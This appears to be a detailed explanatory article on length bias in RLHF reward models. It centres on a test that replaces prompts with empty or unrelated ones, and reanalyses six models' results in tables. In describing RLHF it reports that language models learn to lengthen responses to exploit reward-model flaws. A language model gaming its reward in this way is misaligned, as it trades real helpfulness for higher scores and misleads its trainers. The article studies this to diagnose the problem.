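# Testing whether reward models prefer longer responses regardless of the prompt

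## Reward models, length bias and the idea of removing the prompt

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would like the response to that prompt. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its later responses score higher. Training therefore also favours responses that score well because of flaws in the reward model. For example, if long responses score well whether or not the extra words help, the language model learns to write longer responses.

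A response can be a good answer to one prompt and useless for another, so a reward model's score should depend on both the prompt and the response. One simple check is to remove the prompt, or replace it with an unrelated one, and see whether the model still ranks two responses in the same order. The idea comes from older research on natural language inference, where it uncovered serious faults in standard datasets and researchers then disputed what such a result proves.

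### What the training loss can and cannot detect

Each training record has three parts: a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. In the standard setup, as *Tulu 3* (2024) describes it, a judge looks at two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The judge is often a human annotator and sometimes another AI model. Nobody writes down a correct score, so the training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

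$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma(\Delta r), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ under prompt $x$, and $\Delta r = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$ is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5. Since $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, the predicted chance that a judge would pick the chosen response is 82%. Scores of 102 and 100.5 are also 1.5 apart, so they would give the same 82%. A gap of zero gives 50%.

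The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the judge's actual choice, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

The loss for the pair above is 0.20. It would be 0.69 if the gap were zero and 1.70 if the two scores were swapped. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences and proves that adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves the likelihood unchanged.

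To see what follows, split the score into a part that depends on the prompt, a part that depends on the response and a part that depends on how the two fit together: $r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so $a(x)$ cancels, and the reward gap becomes

$$\Delta r = \big[b(y_c)-b(y_r)\big] + \big[c(x,y_c)-c(x,y_r)\big].$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the two brackets. A reward model with $c$ fixed at zero does not use the prompt, but it can still reduce the loss.

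Ordinary preference data does little to prevent this. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the space of possible responses is far larger than any dataset, so a given response pair typically appears only once, with one prompt. A dataset could instead contain the same two explanations of photosynthesis, one short and one long, under a request for a single sentence and again under a request for full detail, with opposite winners. A reward model that used only $b$ would have to assign the same gap $d$ to both records. Its combined loss, $-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)$, is lowest at $d=0$, where it gives each response a one-half probability of winning. The model could reduce the loss further only by using $c$. Without such records, nothing in the loss forces the model to learn $c$.

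The order in which a reward model learns things also matters. The gradient of the loss with respect to each reward gap $\Delta r$ has magnitude $1-\sigma(\Delta r)$, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero. If some property of the responses alone has already produced a gap of 3, the magnitude is only about 0.05, and little training signal remains for learning anything from the prompt.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the response that annotators chose. High accuracy does not rule out length bias if the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the words and word pieces into which a language model divides text. They add that both responses in a normal record are on topic, so standard training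 never pairs a response with a prompt it wasn't written for.

$b$ can still be useful, because gibberish is worse than a clear sentence under almost any prompt, and a reward model should reflect that. $b$ is a problem when it replaces judgements that need the prompt, and the best-documented example is length.

### Length bias

Length bias is a tendency to score longer responses higher when the extra length does not make them better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) similarly defines it as giving high scores to long responses regardless of their actual helpfulness. A correlation between length and score alone is weaker evidence of bias, since people may have good reason to prefer the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that raters tend to favour thorough explanations with supporting evidence,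 that users sometimes explicitly ask for more detail, and that the right correlation may therefore not be zero.

Before 2023, RLHF researchers had noticed that responses grew longer during training but had mostly attributed this to the optimisation algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the growth to the reward models. They used three preference datasets: human judgements of long-form answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical forum posts (Stack) and synthetic comparisons of dialogue (RLCD). Starting from 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, they trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained a language model against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm at the time. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230.

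To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, one study sorted responses into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Among responses of similar length, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack responses were already close to the length limit before training, so they had little room to grow.

They also replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, which peaked at a target number of tokens. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model did the scoring. On RLCD, the length-only reward did slightly better, 64% to 63%. The judges were language models and may also favor longer responses, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. But when the longest of eight responses from the starting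 model was picked on WebGPT, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, even though these responses averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained model's averaged 118. The judges were therefore not just favoring length, and PPO with the length-only reward had improved something else in the responses.

The preference data favoured longer responses only mildly, but the reward models trained on it favoured them strongly. Always choosing the longer response agreed with the label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also looked at training pairs on which a reward model was confidently wrong, and found that in the overwhelming majority it had scored the longer response higher. This is harder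 to explain by saying that longer answers are often better, because the annotators had preferred the shorter response in those pairs.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They scored 4,000 responses with an ordinary reward model and describe a strong correlation with length, although the rank correlations they report for three models range only from 0.18 to 0.39. After PPO, their Alpaca-based model's responses were about a third longer on average. To correct for this, they train a second, smaller network to capture the length signal so that the main network can learn the rest. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still measures a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score in an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

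All these measurements leave the original prompt in place. They show that scores rise with length, and sometimes that the rise is excessive, but not whether the reward model took the prompt into account. A model that uses every prompt but overvalues detail could produce much the same plot of score against length as a model that ignores the prompts. Telling the two apart requires changing the prompt. Singhal and colleagues briefly mention a field that had already faced the same difficulty.

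### Guessing the answer from half the question

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system labels the pair as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. If the premise is about two dogs running through a field, the hypothesis that there are animals outdoors is an entailment, and the hypothesis that the pets are sitting on a couch is a contradiction. The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so nobody should be able to predict it reliably from the hypothesis alone.

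In 2018 two groups showed that a classifier could predict labels from the hypothesis alone. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a standard neural network for the task on ten datasets without giving it the premise. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) got similar results with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses little more than which words and word pairs occur.

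| Dataset | Commonest label | Hypothesis alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.28% | 69.00% | Poliak and colleagues |
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 35.45% | 55.52% | Poliak and colleagues |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 35.4% | 53.9% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| SPR | 65.44% | 86.57% | Poliak and colleagues |
| SICK | 56.87% | 56.87% | Poliak and colleagues |

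SNLI and MultiNLI were the two largest datasets in the comparison. SPR was a smaller dataset that researchers had generated automatically from existing annotations. On SPR, the network without premises beat 80.6%, the best published result for systems that had them. On SICK, it learned only to predict the most common label.

These experiments are partial-input tests, which hide part of the input to see how well a model can predict from the rest. A high score shows that the visible part contains a clue but, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes, not what the clue is. Gururangan and colleagues, who ran one of the first such tests, had to look for the clues separately. Crowd workers had written the SNLI hypotheses on request, three for each image caption. They often produced contradictions by adding words like "nobody" and "no", and entailments by replacing a specific word with a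 general one, such as "dog" with "animal". A count of tokens showed that length was another clue. Half of all hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments, probably because workers made many entailments by deleting words from the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test examples into easy ones, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong, and ran three leading NLI systems on both. The best system scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The results could also be read more mildly, since a system that used only those clues would do very badly on the hard examples, and this one got nearly three quarters of them right.

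### Two cautions

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't prove a dataset is free of shortcuts. They built a version of SNLI in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the label written out as a word. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, while one that sees both sentences gets everything right without any inference. Testing the premise alone would reveal this shortcut, so they built another version with a code word in each sentence. The two code words together determine the label, but neither does alone.

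They then found a natural example. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 70.10% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. When it was also given the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, correctly classifying 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera". That word wouldn't help a person, but it helped the classifier because people near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data.

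Reward models can also rely on shortcuts of this kind. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists overlap bias, the use of words shared between two texts as a cue, alongside length bias. A reward model that favoured responses for repeating the prompt's words would change its choices when the prompt changed. A test that removes the prompt would then suggest that the model judges how well a response answers the prompt, even though it was relying on shared words.

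Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) give the opposite caution in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A hypothesis-only classifier is a separate model. Its success shows that the data contain a clue, but a model trained on both sentences may not depend on it. They compare this to a student whose study materials contain accidental hints. With half of each question covered, the student must use the hints, but given the whole question, the student may still learn the subject.

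To find out, they took examples that a premise-blind or word-counting model had labelled correctly, and edited the context by hand so that the correct label changed while the other sentence stayed the same. In one example, the hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this, because it has her walking the animal in a green field. The edited premise, in which the ox carries her across the Sahara, entails it. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before and get the edited example wrong. They made 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task in which a further sentence strengthens or weakens an inference, and used them to test a RoBERTa model trained on the full, unedited data.

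RoBERTa's accuracy on the related task was about 75%. On the SNLI half, its accuracy depended on the direction of the edit. It was 90% when the edit turned a contradiction into an entailment and 76% to 78% for most other directions, but only 42% when the edit turned a neutral example into an entailment. The average over the six directions was 73%, against 91% on the ordinary test set. The model plainly used the premise, but it was less accurate when the clue suggested the wrong label. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input tests "agnostic warning signs", which fits their data better than the flat denial in their title.

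Later work on more datasets also finds mixed results. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) test a trained model without editing examples by hand. They keep each hypothesis and replace its premise with one from a randomly drawn example. Leaving the premise blank would be easier, but a blank premise is unlike anything in the training data, so an unchanged answer might mean that the model never used the premise, or only that it behaves oddly on unfamiliar input. Two unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral, so they took the cases where the model had originally given another label and counted how often the swap changed its answer.

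Models trained on RTE, a small entailment dataset, changed their answer at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI the rate ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%, so some models kept their answer in about half the cases even though the premise was now unrelated to the hypothesis. The rate did not depend simply on how strong the clue in the data was. Reading-comprehension models changed their answers more than 95% of the time, even though partial input alone was highly predictive in their datasets. Ordinary accuracy did not predict the rate either. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped examples to T5-large's MultiNLI training data, its share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the normal test stayed at 89.3%.

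Blanking and swapping can also be used on reward models, and Cai and colleagues have since applied both to six of them. Swapping is harder to interpret here, because a hypothesis paired with an unrelated premise in natural language inference has a correct label, neutral, while two responses paired with an unrelated prompt have no correct ranking. For example, if two answers to a question about tax law are paired with a request for a soup recipe, both are off topic, and no annotator has judged which is the better response to that request.

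## The empty-prompt and swapped-prompt test on six reward models

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment of this kind in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. Most of the paper presents a new way of training reward models, but an earlier section uses the prompt test to show that ordinary reward models have a length bias. They trained six reward models on human preferences, then replaced the prompts in a held-out set of response pairs. Each model still picked the same response in roughly nine pairs out of ten, and its accuracy barely changed.

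Cai and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in February 2025, revised it that May, and published it at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The website Papernotes has a summary of the conference version under the same title. The summary gives the same rounded results for the prompt test, about 60% accuracy and over 85% agreement. It also lists two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but only in the comparison of training methods. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

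### Training the six models

The data come from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote both the messages and the replies, then ranked the replies to each message. Cai and colleagues kept only the opening message of each English conversation and the replies to it. They used the best reply (rank 0) as the chosen response and the second-best (rank 1) as the rejected response.

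Comparing the two best replies makes the task hard and also affects how much the prompt can matter. Volunteers will usually rank a reply that misses the question near the bottom. The top two probably both answer it and differ in things like detail, accuracy and tone, some of which a reader can judge without seeing the question. Even a reward model that used prompts well might therefore lose less accuracy from an empty or swapped prompt on these pairs than on pairs with one off-topic reply.

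Cai and colleagues set aside 10% of the pairs for evaluation. They used 30% of the remainder for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to imitate good responses, and the other 70% to train the reward models.

The six reward models were built from the Base and Instruct versions of three language models: Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The number before the B is the size in billions of parameters. Base versions have learned only to predict text, while Instruct versions have been trained further by their developers to follow instructions. The Base versions went through supervised fine-tuning before reward training, and the Instruct versions went straight to reward training. All six reward models learned from the same preference pairs, and they come from only three model families.

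### Scoring each pair under three prompts

Each reward model scored every evaluation pair with its original prompt and with two replacements. For the empty-prompt test, Cai and colleagues replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt". The model still received text in place of the request, but that text was the same for every pair, so the scores could differ only because of the responses.

The swapped-prompt test replaced each prompt with one drawn at random from another example. Both responses in a pair received the same replacement prompt.

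Suppose the original prompt asks how long to boil an egg, and a reward model gives 1.4 to the response annotators chose and 0.6 to the one they rejected. With an empty prompt, the scores might be 0.9 and 0.5, and with a borrowed question about French history, they might be −1.1 and −0.8. The model's preference under the empty prompt agrees with its original preference, but its preference under the swapped prompt does not, because the rejected response now scores higher.

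Write $\Delta r_i(x)$ for the reward gap of pair $i$ under prompt $x$, $x_i$ for its original prompt and $x'_i$ for the replacement. Over $N$ pairs, the two measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\Delta r_i(x'_i)>0\big], \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}\Delta r_i(x_i)=\operatorname{sign}\Delta r_i(x'_i)\big].$$

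The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only accuracy uses the annotators' labels, so a model could have perfect agreement and still be wrong on most pairs.

Cai and colleagues call agreement "consistency". Each rate measures how often one model agrees with itself under two prompts, although their description of consistency "across different reward models" could suggest that they compared the six models with one another. Later experiments measure how often two separately trained reward models agree.

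Both measures use only the order of the two scores. In the example, the French history question lowered both scores by a lot, which is sensible because neither response is about French history. If it had lowered them by the same amount, their order would have stayed the same and the pair would have counted as agreement. A reward model could therefore penalise both responses equally for being off topic and still get an agreement rate of 100%. High agreement is evidence about how a model ranks responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't show that a mismatch between prompt and response leaves the scores unchanged.

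### Accuracy and agreement

| Reward model | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, empty prompt | Agreement, empty prompt | Accuracy, swapped prompt | Agreement, swapped prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 63.86% | 64.13% | 89.40% | 64.40% | 87.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 57.07% | 60.05% | 88.32% | 60.33% | 90.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 56.25% | 60.05% | 89.40% | 61.41% | 85.24% |
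| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 62.77% | 65.22% | 92.12% | 60.87% | 90.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.04% | 62.23% | 88.60% | 60.60% | 89.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.88% | 58.15% | 88.59% | 56.25% | 87.26% |

Average accuracy over the six models was 60.1% with the original prompts, 61.6% with the empty prompt and 60.6% with swapped prompts. Five of the six models were more accurate with the words "empty prompt" than with the original prompts, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was less accurate by under one percentage point.

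Cai and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences "are not primarily driven by the prompts". They also describe a bias towards the chosen response even when neither response fits the prompt. The models' input doesn't show which response annotators chose, so this bias means that something in the responses themselves predicts the annotators' choice, and that the reward models have learned to use it.

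Srikanth and Rudinger's objection to hypothesis-only classifiers does not apply to these results, because the same model that was trained on full examples is tested with the replaced prompts. The results are therefore direct evidence about how that model behaves.

### How precise the figures are

The evaluation set appears to contain 368 pairs, because all 18 accuracies in the table correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 368, such as 235 for 63.86% and 207 for 56.25%. A separate breakdown of the evaluation set into six groups fits the same total. If 368 pairs are 10% of the data, the full set has about 3,680 pairs, of which about 2,300 went to reward training. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands or more that public reward models often learn from.

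With 368 pairs and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/368}$, or about 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about five points either way. The lowest accuracy with original prompts, 56.25%, is about 2.4 standard errors above guessing, so even the weakest model had probably learned something. But the table isn't enough to rank the six models reliably or to conclude that larger models do worse, although the 1.5-billion-parameter models happen to score well.

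The same caution applies to the five models that improved when the prompt was removed. If each model were equally likely to improve or get worse, at least five of the six would improve about 11% of the time. The models also share training data and test pairs, so their results are not independent.

### Counting the changed choices

A model can have similar accuracy with two prompts and still make different choices on many pairs. Qwen2-1.5B-Base got 235 pairs right with the original prompts and 236 with the empty prompt. Those two sets could have had as few as 103 pairs in common, which would have given an agreement rate of 28%. The actual rate was 89.4%, with the model making the same choice on 329 of 368 pairs and changing it on 39.

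The accuracies show which way those 39 choices went. Suppose $g$ changes were gains, from the rejected response to the chosen one, and $l$ were losses in the other direction. Then $g+l=39$ and $g-l=236-235=1$, so $g=20$ and $l=19$. The full breakdown for this model is:

| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | Right with empty prompt | Wrong with empty prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with original prompt | 216 | 19 | 235 |
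| Wrong with original prompt | 20 | 113 | 133 |
| Total | 236 | 132 | 368 |

The model chose the response that annotators preferred in 235 pairs when given the question, and it made the same choice in 216 of those without the question. Adding the question changed the model's choice to the annotators' preference in 19 pairs and away from it in 20. The question therefore affected about a tenth of this model's choices and had no measurable effect on its accuracy.

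The same calculation works for the other models:

| Reward model | Choices changed by the empty prompt | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 39 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 43 | 27 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 39 | 26.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42 | 21.5 | 20.5 |

The counts of changed choices in the last three rows end in a half, so they cannot be exactly right. A few tied scores or small errors in the published rates would explain the halves. Either way, the counts should be close.

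Across the six models, emptying the prompt changed 234 choices, about 11% of the total. With the original prompt, the models had picked the response annotators preferred in roughly 100 of those cases and the rejected response in the other 134. If the models had been using the prompt to judge which response answered the question better, they should have picked the preferred response in most of these cases when they had the original prompt.

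This comparison is more precise than comparing two separate accuracies, because the pairs on which the model's choice did not change cancel out. For Qwen2-1.5B-Base, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{39}/368$, or 1.7 points. The measured effect of having the original prompt was −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −3.6 to +3.1. The data rule out a large contribution from the prompt, but not one of two or three points.

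None of the swapped-prompt agreement rates corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 368, although all the swapped-prompt accuracies do. Cai and colleagues may have calculated the agreement rates over a different number of pairs. If the rates do apply to 368 pairs, swapping changed about 35 to 54 choices per model.

Llama-3.1-8B-Base showed the largest difference in either test. It got 19 more pairs right with random prompts than with the correct ones, gaining about two pairs for each one it lost. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, but the two tests make twelve comparisons between original and replaced prompts. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one difference this large about one time in nine.

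A correct prompt might lower accuracy because the model learned too little about prompts to use them well. There were about 2,300 training pairs, each with its own prompt, so much of $c$, the part of the score that depends on the fit between prompt and response, could reflect accidents of particular examples. On a new pair, such a $c$ would add noise to a moderately useful $b$, the part that depends on the response alone. Replacing every prompt with the same two words would remove some of that noise. But random prompts would add noise of their own, so this explanation does not account well for Llama-3.1-8B-Base's gain with them.

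The Base and Instruct models also differed with swapped prompts. All three Base models got more pairs right (by 2, 12 and 19 pairs), while all three Instruct models got fewer right (by 7, 9 and 6). Perhaps the Instruct models had already learned from their developers' training how a response should relate to a request, and kept some of that ability. The losses are too small to show whether this is the explanation.

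### Agreement compared with chance

An agreement rate of 89% should be compared with the rate expected by chance, which is well above zero because there are only two responses to choose from. If Qwen2-1.5B-Base had made its choices under the two prompts independently, with the same accuracies as before, it would have picked the chosen response both times in $0.6386\times0.6413$, or 41%, of pairs and the rejected response both times in $0.3614\times0.3587$, or 13%. Chance agreement is therefore about 54% for this model and between 51% and 54% for the others.

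The usual correction for this is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the observed agreement gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.894-0.539}{1-0.539} \approx 0.77.$$

A model would have a kappa of 0.77 if it kept its choice on 77% of pairs whatever the prompt and made a new, independent choice on the other 23%. About half of the new choices would match the old ones by chance, which is why only 11% of choices changed. So the prompt may have mattered for about twice as many pairs as that 11%. For the six models, kappa lies between 0.76 and 0.83 in the empty-prompt test and between 0.70 and 0.80 in the swapped-prompt test. These values are still high, which supports the conclusion that most of the models' choices stay the same without the original prompt.

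The correction also matters for comparisons with natural language inference, where some of the models that Elazar and colleagues tested changed their answers at least 97% of the time. A reward model can't be expected to change its choice that often. It chooses between two responses, with no third option like "neutral", so if replacing the prompt made its choice completely random, the choice would change only about half the time.

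Agreement also doesn't reflect changes that leave the order the same. If a reward gap falls from 3.0 to 0.2, the predicted probability that a judge would pick the first response falls from 95% to 55%, yet the pair still counts as agreement. A model can therefore have high agreement even if most of its confidence depends on the prompt.

### Objections to the design

The words "empty prompt" are as unfamiliar an input as a blank premise, and a language model might even treat them as a request. The swapped-prompt test partly addresses this concern because it uses ordinary questions from the same dataset and gives nearly the same average agreement, 88.4% compared with 89.4% for the empty prompt. Strange input would also be more likely to change a model's choices than to preserve them, so it would explain low agreement better than high agreement.

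A harder objection is that a model might use the prompt when it has one and still reach the same judgment without it, because responses often reveal what question they answer. If someone asks for 17 × 24, the model might recognize that "17 × 24 = 398" is wrong without seeing the prompt, since the product is 408, but need the prompt to judge a bare "398". High agreement on a set full of self-explanatory responses would then be little evidence of how the model judges responses that depend on the question.

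To separate these cases, the researchers would need pairs in which changing the prompt changes which response is better, like the hand-edited examples that Srikanth and Rudinger built for natural language inference. Each OpenAssistant pair has only one prompt and one label, so whether a reward model changes its choice under a random prompt doesn't establish whether it chose correctly.

A human baseline would help interpret the reward models' 62%. If volunteers who saw the same response pairs without the questions also picked the annotators' choice 62% of the time, the reward models' result would be no cause for alarm. If the volunteers did no better than chance, the reward models would have to be relying on something that people do not see or do not value. Cai and colleagues ran only one human check, on different material. Twenty volunteers each judged ten pairs from a set that OpenAI's language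 model GPT-4o had rewritten, and their choices matched the labels 90.5% of the time.

The experiment also made only two drastic replacements and didn't test a harmless change to the prompt, such as a paraphrase, so it can't separate the effect of the question's content from the effect of changing the wording at all. If rewording a question changed 10% of a model's choices, a change of 11% after removing the question would mean that its content had almost no effect. If rewording changed only 1%, most of the 11% would be due to the content.

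The models' weak accuracy also limits the result. The agreement rate can't exceed 100% minus the difference between a model's accuracy with the original prompts and its accuracy without them. If the responses alone allowed an accuracy of at most 65% on this dataset, a reward model that reached 90% with the original prompts could have an agreement rate of at most 75%. The six models reached only 56% to 64% with the prompts, so they had very little accuracy to lose. Their high agreement may partly reflect how little they had learned, and a stronger reward model trained on more data could behave differently.

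Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and leave models of 13 billion parameters and above to future work. They also ran the prompt test on only one dataset. They trained further reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data, but evaluated those on rewritten pairs, not with replaced prompts. The test therefore firmly establishes only that six small reward models, trained on a few thousand pairs of good replies, ranked most new pairs the same way whether or not they were given the question.

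That finding doesn't show which property of the responses the models preferred. On their conference slides, Cai and colleagues say this part of their work shows that reward models consistently score longer responses higher. That claim depends on their separate measurements of response length, because accuracy and agreement don't account for length.

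## Whether the preference that survives is a preference for length

A very simple reward model could give a response one point for every word, and another could take off a point for every spelling mistake. Neither uses the prompt. Given a 200-word answer with three misspellings and a 50-word answer with none, the word counter scores the long one higher and the spelling checker scores the short one higher. Replacing the prompt with the words "empty prompt", or with a question about French history, changes neither result. Leaving ties aside, each model has an agreement rate of 100% on any dataset, and its accuracy does not depend on the prompt.

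The same holds for any score $b(y)$ that depends only on the response, whatever $b$ measures. Agreement rates of 85% to 92% therefore show that something in the responses decides most choices, but they don't show what it is. It could be length, bullet points, politeness, good grammar or the number of facts.

A low agreement rate would not rule out length bias either. Suppose a reward model scores a response on how well it answers the prompt, then adds 0.01 points per word. If two answers are equally good but one is 100 words longer, the longer one scores one point higher and has a 73% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. That model has a length bias, but replacing the prompt with an unrelated one could still change many of its choices, because most of its reward gaps come from how well the responses fit the prompt.

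In their appendix, Cai and colleagues conclude from the agreement rates only that "other response-related factors" drive the models' preferences, and they use separate measurements for length. The Papernotes summary of their paper instead treats the agreement rates themselves as a sign that the models score by length.

### Scores and lengths under three prompts

Cai and colleagues plotted score against response length for two of the six reward models, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the original prompts, the empty prompt and swapped prompts. They describe a strong linear correlation in all three cases but give no coefficients.

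The empty-prompt plot is the most useful of the three. A plot that uses the original prompts mixes answers to different questions, so $a(x)$, the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, could vary with length. For instance, questions that call for long answers might also raise the score of any response. The empty prompt keeps $a(x)$ constant, so its plot directly shows how length relates to the preference that remains without the question.

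The slope is still measured across responses to different questions, while the agreement rate compares two responses to the same question. A recipe is usually longer than a reply to a greeting, so a model that scored recipes higher than replies to greetings would produce an upward slope even if it did not score the longer of two recipes higher.

The relation between length and score may also be nonlinear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trains a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the fitted curve rises almost linearly for short responses and flattens for longer ones, and in some cases it dips slightly for the longest. If the OpenAssistant models behave similarly, an extra 100 words would raise the score of a 50-word answer more than that of a 500-word one.

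### Accuracy by difference in length

Always picking the longer response would match the annotators' preference in 220 of the 368 pairs in the evaluation set, or 59.78%. The six reward models average 60.1% with the original prompts, so they predict the annotators' preferences about as well as this length rule does. Three of the models beat the rule and three do worse, each by about four points or less.

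Models with similar accuracy can make different choices, so a further breakdown by Cai and colleagues is more informative. They grouped the pairs by the length of the chosen response minus the length of the rejected one and reported the accuracy of three models in each group. The group sizes in the table below are reconstructed, as explained after it.

| Chosen length minus rejected length | Pairs (reconstructed) | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
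|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 or less | 33 | 9.10% | 18.19% | 18.19% |
| −100 to −50 | 33 | 6.06% | 15.16% | 9.10% |
| −50 to 0 | 77 | 38.96% | 29.87% | 40.26% |
| 0 to 50 | 109 | 84.40% | 81.65% | 67.89% |
| 50 to 100 | 49 | 89.79% | 91.84% | 79.59% |
| 100 or more | 67 | 95.52% | 88.46% | 88.06% |

Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct matched the annotators' choice 96% of the time when the response they preferred was at least 100 units longer than the other, and 9% of the time when it was at least 100 units shorter.

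Length is probably measured in words. Cai and colleagues do not state the unit for this table, but elsewhere they use the same notation to set limits in words. Characters are unlikely, because half of the pairs differ by less than 50, and 50 characters is shorter than a typical sentence.

The group sizes are inferred from the percentages. For example, 6.06% is 2 out of 33 and 84.40% is 92 out of 109. Groups of 33, 33, 77, 109, 49 and 67 pairs fit 17 of the 18 figures and add up to 368, the apparent size of the evaluation set. The exception is 88.46%, which may be a misprint for 88.06% (59 out of 67). The last three groups contain 225 pairs, five more than the 220 in which the chosen response is longer, so five pairs of equal length probably fall in the "0 to 50" group.

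We can use these sizes to turn the accuracies into a more direct measure, the share of pairs in which a model picks the longer response. It does so when it is right about a pair whose chosen response is longer, or wrong about a pair whose chosen response is shorter. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was right about 200 pairs of the first kind and wrong about 108 of the second, so it picked the longer response in 308 of 368 pairs.

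| Share of pairs in which the model picks the longer response (reconstructed) | Under 50 apart (186 pairs) | 50 to 100 apart (82 pairs) | 100 or more apart (100 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 75% | 91% | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77% | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65% | 84% | 86% | 75% |

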